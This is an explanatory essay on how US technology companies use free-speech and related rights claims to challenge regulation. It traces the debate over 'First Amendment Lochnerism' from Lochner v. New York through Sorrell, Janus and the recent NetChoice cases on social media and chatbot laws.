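# How Technology Firms Use Free-Speech and Other Rights Claims Against Regulation

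## How American constitutional law limits regulation

Technology companies in the United States often argue that a proposed rule violates a right. The right may be freedom of speech, the freedom to publish software code, the freedom of open source (software that anyone may use, study and change) or a "right to compute", a newer name for the freedom to own and use computing power without government limits. Programmers and firms made such arguments in the 1990s against export controls on encryption. Social media companies now make them against state laws on teenagers' accounts, and AI developers make them against state laws on training data and generated images. These arguments are deregulatory because a court or legislature that accepts one will block, narrow or repeal a rule on business. The term describes their effect and implies nothing about motive, since a company can believe in the right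 it claims and have the better reading of the law while also saving money by winning.

American judges can strike down statutes that conflict with the Constitution. They almost never strike down ordinary economic rules, such as a minimum wage, but they often strike down restrictions on speech. A company that would almost certainly lose a challenge to an economic rule may well win if it persuades a judge that the rule restricts speech. This difference in treatment dates from the late 1930s, when the Supreme Court abandoned a doctrine that had shielded employers from labor laws for a generation.

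### Lochner v. New York and its overthrow

New York convicted Joseph Lochner, a bakery owner, of breaking a state law that barred bakery employees from working more than sixty hours a week. In 1905 the Supreme Court sided with Lochner by five votes to four. The majority relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause, which forbids a state to take away a person's liberty without due process of law. The Court had already read "liberty" to include a freedom to make contracts, and the cap on hours restricted the contracts that bakers and their employers could make. The Court would still have upheld the law if New York had shown that it served public safety, health, morals or the general welfare.

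Genevieve Lakier's *The First Amendment's Real Lochner Problem* (2020) traces how Justice Rufus Peckham rejected each justification for limiting bakers' hours. He thought baking was not unhealthy enough to warrant interference, and he called the link between a baker's hours and the wholesomeness of the bread "too shadowy and thin". In his view, bakers did not need protection from their employers because they were as intelligent as other workers and could look after themselves. The employer won partly on the basis of his workers' freedom to work longer hours.

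Four justices dissented. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lochner v. New York (1905)*, Justice John Marshall Harlan and two colleagues thought the legislature had reasonable grounds to see a health problem in bakeries. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected more broadly, writing that the Constitution is "made for people of fundamentally differing views". He thought judges should let a majority turn its opinions into law, whether or not the law was wise, unless any rational and fair person would have to admit that it infringed fundamental principles.

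Historians still disagree about the motives behind the law. David Bernstein, who defends the decision, argues that the bakers' union used the law to drive out small bakeshops that employed recent immigrants. Lakier accepts that such motives may have played a part but sees the law as part of a national union campaign for shorter hours. Employers fought that campaign in court, regularly challenging wage and hour laws on constitutional grounds for three decades.

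The Supreme Court stopped resisting economic regulation in two steps. In *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish* (1937), it upheld a minimum wage for women and wrote that "The Constitution does not speak of freedom of contract." A year later, in *United States v. Carolene Products Co.*, a case about a federal ban on shipping skimmed milk mixed with vegetable fat, it held that courts must uphold ordinary commercial regulation if it could rest on some rational basis. The government therefore does not have to prove that the regulation works. Lakier cites a scholar who reads this standard to mean that a judge should strike down a law only if the judge cannot invent a scenario in which a rational legislature might have passed it.

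In a footnote to the same milk case, the Court sketched why speech kept stronger protection. Voters who dislike a wage law can elect new legislators to repeal it, but that remedy fails if legislators can silence their critics. The justices therefore suggested closer scrutiny for laws that, on their face, violate a right written into the Constitution, that obstruct the political process, or that single out minorities. Laws restricting speech fit the first two descriptions, while the Constitution's text contains no general right to freedom of contract against the states. Justice Felix Frankfurter disagreed with the distinction and wanted judges to defer to legislatures on speech as well, but that view almost disappeared after he retired in 1962. Critics now charge instead that businesses use free-speech law to get back what they lost in 1937.

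### Coverage, protection and the choice of test

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech, and it binds the states through the Fourteenth Amendment, on which *Lochner* also relied. Lawyers divide a free-speech dispute into two questions. The first, called coverage, is whether the First Amendment applies to an activity at all. The second, called protection, is whether a rule on a covered activity survives the court's test. Some things people do with words are not covered. For example, two firms that agree to fix prices do so by talking, but courts do not treat antitrust law as censorship.

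Courts can disagree about whether a law regulates speech or conduct, and the answer may determine whether the law survives. Colorado banned licensed counselors from practicing "conversion therapy", which aims to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity, on minors. Two lower courts treated the ban as a rule on professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, so they applied minimal scrutiny and upheld it, according to *The First Amendment in Therapy* (2026). In March 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Supreme Court treated it as a rule on speech because Kaley Chiles, the counselor who sued, works with clients only by talking. By eight votes to one, the justices sent the case back for review under a much stricter test and, SCOTUSblog reported, strongly hinted that the ban would fail it.

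In its commentary *SCOTUS to Colorado*, NetChoice, the trade association that represents Meta, YouTube, Reddit and other online services, concludes that a state cannot escape the First Amendment by relabeling speech as conduct. However, a California judge left in force a rule on personalized feeds for minors, reasoning that such a feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

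Once a judge finds that the First Amendment covers the regulated activity, the judge must decide which test applies. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court sorted laws into three groups. Laws that target protected speech because of what it communicates face strict scrutiny. Laws that burden protected speech only incidentally face intermediate scrutiny. Laws that restrict only unprotected speech, such as obscenity, get rational-basis review, as ordinary economic rules do. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* notes, however, that when a law regulates conduct and burdens speech as a side effect, the Court has sometimes used intermediate scrutiny and sometimes something close to rational-basis review.

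A hypothetical rule shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a state requires every chatbot to end a session with a minor after one hour. Existing laws on companion chatbots are milder. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* reports that several states require reminders that the user is talking to an AI, typically every three hours, and that Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors. Now suppose a company sues to block the one-hour limit.

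If the judge treats session length as a feature of a product, like the closing time of an amusement arcade, rational-basis review applies and the state wins. Its lawyers need only offer a plausible reason for the limit, such as preventing lost sleep or emotional dependence, without showing that an hour is the right limit or that reminders would fail.

If the judge instead finds that the cap restricts speech but is content-neutral, because it cuts off conversations about algebra and heartbreak at the same minute, intermediate scrutiny applies. The state must show that the rule advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. This case could go either way. Florida barred children under 14 from certain social media platforms and required parental consent at 14 and 15. Bloomberg Government's *Florida's Teen Social Media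 Ban Gets Blocked Temporarily* quotes the trial judge, who applied intermediate scrutiny and called the restrictions "an extraordinarily blunt instrument". The Media Law Resource Center's *Digital Media* reported in December 2025 that the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, had applied the same test and decided 2–1 that the law would likely survive. MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the appeals court again found the law likely constitutional.

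If a legislature exempts tutoring chatbots from a time limit on chatbot use, the rule becomes content-based, meaning that it depends on the subject or message of the speech. An official must look at what a conversation is about to know whether the limit applies. Courts then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the rule is the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. Protecting children would count as compelling, but a company could point to other states' reminder laws or to parental controls as less restrictive alternatives, and the rule would probably fall. Exceptions meant to spare valuable speech can thus make a law easier to attack.

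The closest real match to the invented rule is the Virginia law that the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia considered in *NetChoice v. Jones* (2026). The law limited children under 16 to one hour a day on each social media platform unless a parent agreed to change the limit. It exempted interactive games and services that consist mainly of news, sports, entertainment, online shopping or material chosen by the provider. Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles held that these exemptions made the law content-based. She accepted that Virginia had a compelling interest, but found that the state could have promoted existing parental controls instead, and that the law forced adults to prove their age before they could reach lawful speech. She also thought the law would fail intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test, partly because it exempted games, which can be addictive too.

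A law can survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard of review. The Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026) concerned an Ohio law on parental consent for children's social media accounts. According to Internet Cases, a legal blog, the law was content-based and faced strict scrutiny, but survived. One judge wrote the lead opinion, another agreed only with the result and the third dissented, so the case offers other states limited guidance.

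Because the choice of test strongly affects the outcome, lawyers fight hardest over which one applies, and critics accuse judges of choosing the test that gives the result they want. In *Paxton*, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law that makes sexually explicit websites check visitors' ages. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a commentary on the case from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls this an evasion and argues that the Court sometimes "invents workarounds" when the usual test would produce a result the justices may not favor.

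Courts apply a separate version of the middle test to limits on commercial speech. The state must show a substantial interest and a rule that directly advances it without going further than necessary. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the Supreme Court has described commercial speech as speech relating to "the proposal of ...", such as advertising, though lower courts disagree about how much further the category extends. An advertisement that promises parents a safe chatbot is commercial speech, but a chatbot's explanation of the French Revolution probably is not, even if the user pays for it. Courts may apply an even more lenient test to factual disclosures that a state requires from businesses.

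### How a company stops a law before it takes effect

A company can wait until the state enforces a rule against it and then bring an as-applied challenge, which argues that this particular application is unconstitutional. Technology trade groups usually prefer a facial challenge, which asks the court to block the law in all or most of its applications and so can protect a whole industry with one suit. They often file these challenges before anyone has enforced the law.

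Facial challenges carry a heavy burden of proof, as the Supreme Court stressed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). A court must compare all of a law's unconstitutional applications with all of its legitimate ones. NetChoice lost on this point in October 2026, when it challenged a Georgia law that requires parental consent for social media accounts held by children under 16. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) reports that the judges criticized the group for not supplying even a full list of its own members that the law covered. A challenger to the chatbot rule would likewise have to account for customer-service bots, game characters and companion apps as well as the well-known assistants. How a lawyer frames the challenge can matter as much as the evidence. In Virginia, Judge Giles let NetChoice avoid the comparison because it argued that the exemptions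 in the statute's text made every application unconstitutional.

Challengers usually seek a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks the law while the lawsuit continues. A challenger must show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. In speech cases, showing a probable win tends to establish the other three, because courts regard even a brief loss of First Amendment freedom as irreparable and see a public benefit in upholding constitutional rights. Judge Giles reasoned this way and granted an injunction against Virginia's law in February 2026. A divided appeals court refused to lift it in August, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits*. Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media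 Limits* reported that one judge signaled support for keeping it at a hearing in October. The law took effect in January 2026, but the state has been unable to enforce it against NetChoice's members for most of the year.

A company's challenge to a regulation can fail. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal judge to suspend Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images of real people. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that the judge refused, finding "without hesitation" that the balance weighed heavily in the state's favor.

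### The four-step pattern

Rights claims against technology rules tend to follow the same course:

1. A company or its allies describe the regulated activity as speech or as some other freedom.
2. They name a holder of the right, who may be the firm, its users or the people who listen and read.
3. They argue that the right triggers a stricter test, or entitles them to an exemption.
4. A court blocks the rule, or legislators narrow or drop it.

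The second step matters because a firm that wants to keep teenagers online is a less sympathetic plaintiff than a teenager who wants to read, and courts often let the firm assert the teenager's rights along with its own. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a trade group defeated a California ban on selling violent video games to minors by relying on the minors' own rights. Judge Giles followed that precedent and let NetChoice assert the rights of users of all ages. In the Ohio case, however, the court held that the group could not speak for minors because its commercial interest in maximizing their engagement was in tension with their welfare, according to Internet Cases. *Lochner* raised the same doubt, since the employer in that case invoked his workers' liberty.

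Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argued that the law targeted addiction and burdened speech only incidentally, and that its age checks resembled those for buying alcohol. If the appeals court accepts that description, it may apply a less demanding test.

### Constitutional rights, statutory immunities and political freedoms

Companies often speak of their "rights" without distinguishing three kinds of claim that differ in source and strength. A constitutional right binds every legislature in the country. If the Supreme Court holds that the First Amendment protects an activity, Congress cannot reverse that holding by statute, so changing it takes a later Court decision or a constitutional amendment.

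A legislature can withdraw an immunity it has granted by statute. The main example of such an immunity is Section 230, the 1996 federal law that shields online services from being treated as the publisher of what others post. The protection is limited to what the law's text covers. In the Georgia case, NetChoice also used Section 230 to challenge a ban on targeting minors with ads based on their personal data. The judges rejected the argument because the ban governs what the platforms themselves do.

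Political appeals to freedom have no legal force of their own. When Judge Giles blocked Virginia's law, NetChoice told the public that its time limit was no different from rationing the time a person spends reading a newspaper or having a conversation. A court would apply the tests for coverage and protection to such a comparison, but a lawmaker persuaded by it may vote against a bill even if a judge would have upheld the law. Appeals to open source and the right to compute have mostly worked through political persuasion, although some legislatures have since written versions of them into statute.

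## The argument that free speech has become a new Lochner

For almost fifty years, judges and legal scholars have accused businesses of using free-speech law to escape economic regulation. They call this First Amendment Lochnerism, after the bakery case, Lochner v. New York. The disagreement is partly legal, over whether advertisements and sales of data deserve strong constitutional protection. It is also historical, since some scholars think businesses took over a doctrine meant to protect dissenters, while others think the doctrine could always serve business. And it is political, because each side suspects the other of valuing free speech only when it likes the speaker.

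### The first warnings, 1976–1980

The Supreme Court first protected commercial speech at the request of consumers. In 1942 it had placed commercial advertising outside the First Amendment, but it changed course in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), a challenge to Virginia's ban on pharmacists advertising prescription drug prices. Lawyers from Public Citizen, Ralph Nader's consumer organization, argued that the ban kept customers from finding better deals, as the law professor Tim Wu recounts in *The Right to Evade Regulation* (The New Republic, 2013). No pharmacist in the case had asked to advertise, so the justices relied on the customers' interest in learning the prices.

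Justice William Rehnquist, one of the Court's most conservative members, dissented alone. He predicted that the consequences of raising commerce to the level of the marketplace of ideas would be "far reaching indeed".

In a 1979 law review article, Thomas Jackson and John Calvin Jeffries argued that a price advertisement helps people buy and sell on good terms but adds little to self-government or personal expression. Since 1937, constitutional law had left the terms of buying and selling to legislatures. They concluded that by protecting advertisements, the Court had brought back the values of *Lochner* "as components of freedom of speech".

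Rehnquist made the comparison a year later, in his dissent from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). The Court struck down a New York regulator's ban on utility advertising that encouraged people to use more electricity, and it announced the intermediate-scrutiny test for commercial speech that judges still apply. He compared the decision to "the bygone era of *Lochner v. New York*", when justices struck down economic rules based on their own ideas about how a state should carry out its policies. Under the test, judges must decide whether a rule restricts more speech than necessary, which they can hardly do without weighing other rules the state might have chosen.

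In *Corporate Speech & the First Amendment* (2015), the Harvard law professor John Coates gives a later example. The Federal Trade Commission ordered the pomegranate-juice company POM Wonderful to support its unqualified health claims with at least two randomized controlled trials. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the government had a substantial interest in preventing misleading claims, but thought that one good trial might be enough. Coates objects that the judges cited no research on how far a single trial can be trusted. A defender of the ruling could reply that a rigid two-trial rule would keep some truthful health information from the public.

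### Sorrell v. IMS Health

The case that brought data companies into the debate concerned pharmacy records. Pharmacies record which doctor wrote each prescription they fill, and many sell those records to data miners such as IMS Health. The data miners compile reports on individual doctors' prescribing habits and lease them to makers of brand-name drugs. The drug makers' sales representatives, known as detailers, use the reports to decide which doctors to visit and how to pitch to them.

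Vermont restricted this trade in 2007. Without a doctor's consent, pharmacies and insurers could not sell records that identified the doctor as the prescriber or let anyone use them for marketing, and drug companies could not use them for marketing. The law made exceptions for purposes including health care research, law enforcement and educational messages to patients. The same act funded a program to teach doctors about cheaper treatments. In formal findings, legislators said that detailing raised costs, gave doctors one-sided information and had goals "often in conflict with the goals of the state".

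Three data miners and an association of drug makers sued. The trial judge upheld the law, but an appeals court struck it down. Another appeals court had already upheld similar laws in Maine and New Hampshire, reasoning that the data was a commodity that deserved no more First Amendment protection than beef jerky.

In *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), six U.S. Supreme Court justices, including the liberal Sonia Sotomayor, sided with the companies. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that a university researcher could buy a record that a detailer could not, so the restriction depended on who was speaking and what they wanted to say. The legislature's findings also showed that Vermont had targeted the detailers' message, which Kennedy called viewpoint discrimination. He therefore applied heightened scrutiny, and he thought the law would fail even the more lenient test for commercial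 speech.

Vermont argued that the law protected doctors' privacy, but Kennedy answered that pharmacies could share the records with almost anyone for almost any purpose except marketing. Vermont also argued that the law would lower drug costs and improve public health. Kennedy replied that it would do so only by making salespeople less persuasive, and that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it."

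The state had also argued that its law was ordinary commercial regulation. Kennedy answered by quoting Holmes's dissent in *Lochner*, which said that the Constitution does not enact *Social Statics*, a book by Herbert Spencer, a Victorian philosopher who opposed most economic regulation. Kennedy added that the Constitution "does enact the First Amendment."

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, considered the law a routine regulation of an industry. In his view, Vermont had withheld data that existed only because the government made pharmacies collect it, and had neither forbidden nor required anyone to say anything. Breyer noted that regulators constantly draw distinctions based on content and speaker. The Food and Drug Administration controls advertisements for drugs but not for furniture, and a car dealer who obtains credit scores from customers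 seeking loans may not use credit data to find new customers. If every such rule triggered heightened scrutiny, he argued, judges would take over choices that belong to legislatures, as they had in the *Lochner* era. He would have upheld the law even under the commercial-speech test, partly because the record contained no evidence that the data circulated widely in Vermont.

Technology companies and their critics often cite Sorrell v. IMS Health for the proposition that data is speech. Justice Kennedy wrote that the Court had treated the creation and dissemination of information as speech, and that there was "a strong argument" for treating the prescription records the same way, but he decided the case without settling the point. He reasoned that even if the records were a mere commodity, Vermont had denied them to disfavored speakers, and he compared this to a law forbidding trade magazines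 to buy ink.

The Constitutional Accountability Center (2012), a progressive legal organization, warned that the decision would make it hard to justify privacy rules for companies such as Google and Amazon. That reading is plausible but goes further than the opinion. Kennedy wrote that Vermont might have had a stronger case if it had banned sale and disclosure except in narrow circumstances, and he pointed to the federal health privacy law as a model. A broad privacy law with few exceptions may therefore be safer from a free-speech challenge than a narrow one aimed at advertisers. Legislators usually write narrow laws because exceptions win over opponents.

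The outside briefs split unexpectedly for a free-speech case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, supported Vermont, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the financial-data company Bloomberg and the think tank TechFreedom supported the data miners.

### A business campaign or an older tendency

Wu describes the history of the modern First Amendment as a takeover. The doctrine grew out of cases brought by unpopular minorities, such as the Jehovah's Witnesses whose children refused to salute the flag in the 1940s. These families had no hope of winning in the legislature. Wu contrasts them with the oil industry, which spent $140 million on lobbying in 2012 and then, after losing a fight over an anti-bribery rule, asked a court to strike it down as compelled speech. He calls this "a second bite at the apple". The argument echoes the footnote in *Carolene Products*,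 which justified closer judicial review to protect groups that the political process fails.

Wu calls the tactic "First Amendment opportunism", a term from the First Amendment scholar Frederick Schauer. Schauer argued that Americans value free speech so highly that people with other goals try to attach their causes to it. Airlines have claimed a free-speech right to advertise fares without the full cost, and Verizon has claimed one to hand customers' records to the government. A court can find such a claim far-fetched without finding it insincere, so calling a claim opportunistic does not settle whether it is legally correct.

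Shanor, in *The New Lochner* (2016), gives a fuller explanation with two causes. The first is a social movement, led largely by business, that worked to write libertarian ideas into First Amendment doctrine. An often cited piece of evidence is a memo that Lewis Powell, then a corporate lawyer, sent to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in August 1971. Powell urged business to defend the free-enterprise system and suggested that the courts might be the most important means of doing so. President Nixon nominated him to the Supreme Court within two months, and the memo became public only after the Senate had confirmed him. In 1978 Powell wrote the opinion in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, a case in which the Chamber had filed a brief on the winning side. The decision gave corporations a right to spend money on ballot campaigns.

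This account fits *Bellotti* better than *Virginia Pharmacy*, where consumer advocates won and the most conservative justice dissented. Shanor's other cause, which does not depend on anyone's strategy, is that regulators have moved from telling companies how to act toward lighter measures, above all required disclosures. A label on a package looks more like speech than a limit on what the package may contain, so a milder regulation can be easier to challenge.

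Shanor also thinks that speech claims can reach further than *Lochner* did. Nearly everything people do involves communication, so she argues that stringently protecting all speech would have no limit and would make self-government impossible. Kennedy offered one limit in *Sorrell*, writing that the government may regulate conduct even when the rule incidentally affects speech. A ban on racial discrimination in hiring, for example, can force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. Shanor worries that judges now treat the line between speech and conduct as obvious, when drawing it is a choice about how much the government may regulate.

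In *The Early Years of First Amendment Lochnerism* (2016), Jeremy Kessler disputes the assumption that free-speech law left the economy alone until businesses took it over. People have long worried that judges who enforce civil liberties aggressively would weaken democratic control of the economy, and Kessler thinks they had reason to. He advises today's critics to stop defending "an illusory tradition" of economically neutral enforcement and to present themselves as legal reformers.

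In *The Search for an Egalitarian First Amendment* (2018), Kessler and David Pozen trace the problem to the collapse of an earlier progressive idea of civil liberties, which they describe as collective, friendly to government and centered on labor. They doubt that the usual theories of free speech can restore it. Appeals to truth, autonomy or democracy do not settle whether a state may limit campaign spending, because both sides can make them.

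Kessler and Pozen find the narrower arguments that lawyers already make more useful. A court can apply the First Amendment to fewer activities, or apply it less strictly. It can ask whether both sides of a case have speech interests. For example, a privacy rule that limits a data seller may make customers freer to read and search without being watched. Or it can look beyond the individual speaker to the quality and accessibility of public debate as a whole.

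### Coates's count of who benefits

Coates tried to measure the shift. He used the Supreme Court Database, which records decisions since 1946, to identify 423 decisions up to 2014 about freedom of speech, press or assembly. He coded the parties as businesses, individuals or others, such as governments and unions, and recorded who won. He compared the years before and after *Virginia Pharmacy*.

| | Before 1976 decision | After 1976 decision |
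|---|---|---|
| Share of cases involving a business | 26% | 34% |
| Business cases per year | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Individual cases per year | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Business win rate | 20% | 55% |
| Individual win rate | 41% | 55% |

Before 1976, every company that persuaded the Court to strike down a law on free-speech grounds was in the business of expression, such as a newspaper or a film distributor. Afterward, drug companies and other ordinary firms began to win cases about speech that was incidental to what they sold.

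Coates then looked at the federal appeals courts, which cannot choose their cases as the Supreme Court can. The number of their decisions citing *Central Hudson* rose from 50 in 1980–1984 to 79 in 2010–2014. Because a citation does not show who won, he read all fourteen of the decisions from 2014. Businesses were parties in ten of them and won five. The plaintiffs included funeral companies that wanted to use trade names and an insurance-claims manager that wanted to steer customers to its own affiliate.

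Coates acknowledges that the Supreme Court's choice of cases may distort his figures. Litigants' choices may also distort them, because litigants tend to settle when the outcome is predictable, which pushes win rates toward 50% whatever the law is. Coates also overstates the Supreme Court figures in his summary, where he writes that nearly half of First Amendment challenges now benefit businesses and trade groups. The business share of the Court's free-speech cases has stayed between 35% and 40% since the late 1980s.

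Free Speech For People's *New York Times Article Shines Light On New Scholarship* (2015) describes Coates as a longtime member of the group's legal advisory committee. The group campaigns against corporate constitutional rights, and Coates helped organize its symposium, from which his article came.

The data support the historical claim that companies outside the media began to win free-speech cases after 1976, but they cannot show that those companies should have lost. They also do not explain why the cases multiplied. Shanor's point about disclosure rules suggests that some of the increase came from governments regulating speech more often.

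Coates bases the legal conclusion on a separate argument about who inside a company is speaking. IMS Health had more than 7,000 employees and thousands of shareholders when it sued Vermont, and its directors and officers together owned less than 3% of the shares. Coates doubts that any of these people wanted to express anything through prescription data. The managers wanted to make money with as little regulation as possible, and most Vermonters among the owners and employees probably had more to gain from the privacy law. Kennedy's opinion instead considered the listeners, citing testimony from some Vermont doctors that targeted visits were "very helpful".

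### Why technology firms are well placed

Drug makers chiefly sell pills and use speech to promote them, while the leading technology companies use computer code to make communication easier. *Silicon Valley's Speech* (Rozenshtein, 2021) argues that this makes technology companies particularly well suited to use the First Amendment against regulation. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sees plausible speech claims against rules on content moderation, surveillance, competition, privacy and consumer protection. A summary of the article, *Technology Giants and the Deregulatory First Amendment* (Rozenshtein, 2021), gives the example of a company that the government orders to help unlock an encrypted device. The company can object that having to write the necessary code is compelled speech.

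His argument also weakens Coates's distinction between media companies and everyone else. A social network can argue that it resembles a newspaper more than a funeral home. If a court agrees, ordinary businesses' losses in speech cases before 1976 no longer count against the network.

Rozenshtein would have courts embrace arguments that companies make on behalf of their users, and credit a company's arguments about its own rights only if they advance society's First Amendment interests. Under this approach, courts would look favorably on a service that refuses to tell the police what a customer has been reading, but would be skeptical of one that invokes its own speech rights to keep selling the customer's reading history.

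It is hard to decide when a company really speaks for its users. Courts disagree about this, as the Virginia and Ohio rulings on NetChoice showed. Users also disagree, since some want a service to remove insults and others want to post them. The Supreme Court has not adopted Rozenshtein's ranking, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it treated the platforms' own choices about their main feeds as protected expression.

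*The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023) proposes a similar reform for corporations generally. Courts would restore the distinction between natural and corporate persons and, in corporate commercial-speech cases, treat consumer welfare as a proxy for the public interest, as they do in antitrust. This would probably preserve *Virginia Pharmacy*, since customers gained from seeing prices. In *Sorrell*, however, judges would have had to decide whether drug marketing helped patients more than it harmed them. Rehnquist complained in 1980 that the Court had begun to make that kind of judgment.

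### The case for strong protection

Floyd Abrams, who represented *The New York Times* in the Pentagon Papers case and later a tobacco company, gave Wu the simplest version of the defense: "It doesn't matter who is speaking." On this view, a fact useful to the public is no less useful because the speaker profits from it, and newspapers sell information too. Kennedy supported the point in *Sorrell* by citing *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which protected criticism of public officials and arose from a paid advertisement. Coates's own data set counts *Sullivan* as a business case.

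Jackson and Jeffries would answer that the advertisement in *Sullivan* was about civil rights, whereas a drug price is only a price. In their view, the subject of the speech matters, not who pays for it. But this distinction is hard to maintain, because a drug company's claim about a treatment may also bear on public arguments about health care, and the majority in *Virginia Pharmacy* thought that separating commercial speech from other speech was too simple.

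Defenders also object that critics use the *Lochner* label in place of an argument about the rule at issue. Hardly any lawyer will defend *Lochner*, so the comparison discredits a decision before anyone has examined it. Even critics disagree about what the comparison means. Lakier notes that people have faulted the 1905 decision for several different errors, so a judge accused of repeating it may not know which one to address. In *Sorrell*, Kennedy replied that the Constitution's text includes freedom of speech but not liberty of contract. Neither his reply nor the *Lochner* label establishes whether a particular sale of data is speech.

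The defenders' most practical argument is that others, such as newspapers, would lose protection too. In the 1930s Louisiana put a 2% tax on the gross receipts of large newspapers at the urging of the politician Huey Long, whom they had criticized. The tax was formally an economic rule for one industry, and a court that deferred to all such rules would have upheld it. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1936.

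Recent events have made this concern more urgent. In the *Vermont Law Review*, Rodney Smolla (2026) describes a First Amendment "under siege" from executive orders and proclamations, and he also discusses attacks on universities. Among the defenses he considers is the ban on viewpoint discrimination, which he treats as a norm that stands above others. The majority in *Sorrell* relied on the same ban. Had Vermont won by arguing that it could target speakers whose goals conflicted with its own, officials hostile to a newspaper or a university could have cited the decision.

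Breyer answered this argument in *Sorrell*. He would strictly limit laws that restrict political speech and allow more regulation of commercial speech, so a ruling against the data miners need not endanger dissidents. How well this works depends on how well judges can tell the two kinds of speech apart. Hostile governments have presented censorship as commercial regulation, as defenders of strong protection expect, and companies have challenged commercial regulation as censorship, as Breyer expected.

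### Lakier's alternative reading of Lochner

Genevieve Lakier accepts that modern free-speech law resembles *Lochner*, but she thinks most critics misidentify the resemblance. They say it lies in judges' failure to defer to legislatures on economic policy. Lakier replies that advertising and corporate speech shape political attitudes when they address the public, so protecting them serves democratic interests as well as economic ones. She sees *Virginia Pharmacy* as an extension of earlier free-speech principles rather than a break with them. She thinks judges defer too much in some areas, such as copyright and access to private property.

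Lakier argues that today's Court makes the same mistake about speakers that the *Lochner* majority made about bakers. As the legal scholar Roscoe Pound pointed out in 1909, the majority treated bakers as their employers' equals and missed that a limit on working hours could make the bakers freer. In Lakier's view, the Court now treats freedom of speech as protection from the government and almost nothing else. The owner of a communications network can therefore defeat a rule meant to give other people a chance to be heard, while those people have no claim against the owner.

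Lakier dates this approach to the 1970s. Before then, the New Deal Court and the Warren Court of the 1950s and 1960s had recognized, if unevenly, a positive right to take part in public debate. She wants to revive that right and extend it to listeners as well as speakers. She admits that this would turn many easy cases into hard ones, because judges would have to decide when restricting one speaker makes others freer. Simply removing protection from commercial speech would avoid that problem, but she thinks it would leave the underlying inequality in place.

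Under her theory, a constitutional interest would support a law that opened a dominant service to more speakers, even if the service objected. The theory would not give the same support to a law that merely reduced the amount of commercial speech, although such a law might be justified in other ways.

### How the accusation changed sides

The most famous modern version of the accusation came in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), a case about union fees. Many states let unions that represented government workers charge employees who declined to join a fee to cover the cost of bargaining for them. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that these fees violate the First Amendment. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned for the majority that making government workers pay a union amounts to making them speak, according to Joseph's *Preliminary Janus Summary*. The National Constitution Center's *Has the First Amendment Been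 Weaponized?* reports that the decision overruled a 41-year-old precedent and invalidated the laws of 22 states.

Kagan's dissent accused the majority of "weaponizing the First Amendment" so that judges could intervene in economic and regulatory policy. She also wrote that the majority had overruled the precedent "because it wanted to", according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court rules mandatory union dues violate free speech rights*. Conservatives responded that the First Amendment had protected people as it was meant to. Caffeinated Thoughts' blog post *On Weaponizing the First Amendment* (2018) argued that people were instead using regulations as weapons against unwilling speakers and believers.

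*Janus* does not fit the story of corporations displacing individuals, because the plaintiff was a state employee and Coates's coding would have counted his victory as a win for an individual. It fits Kessler and Pozen's account better, since the free-speech claim weakened organized labor. In the 1940s, unions had themselves asked the Court to strike down laws against picketing and compulsory union membership, and had generally lost.

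Conservatives took up the accusation when the regulated companies were ones they distrusted. In 2021 Florida and Texas, both with Republican governors, passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts, because officials believed the companies silenced conservatives. The platforms sued on free-speech grounds. As *First Amendment Inversion* recounts, Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the Texas law and suggested that the platforms were engaging in First Amendment Lochnerism. Rehnquist had used this trope from the right in 1980, although the article says only the left had used it before Oldham.

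The article describes conservatives and liberals trading positions. Conservatives had usually held that only the government can violate freedom of speech and that corporations deserve full protection, while liberals were more willing to regulate powerful private speakers. In the platform cases, the states adopted the older liberal arguments and the companies' defenders adopted the older conservative ones. The exchange was uneven, though, because egalitarian arguments like Lakier's reached the Supreme Court only in friend-of-the-court briefs, and no justice adopted them. Kagan, who had condemned the weaponizing of the First Amendment in 2018, wrote the opinion in *Moody* that endorsed the platforms' main argument.

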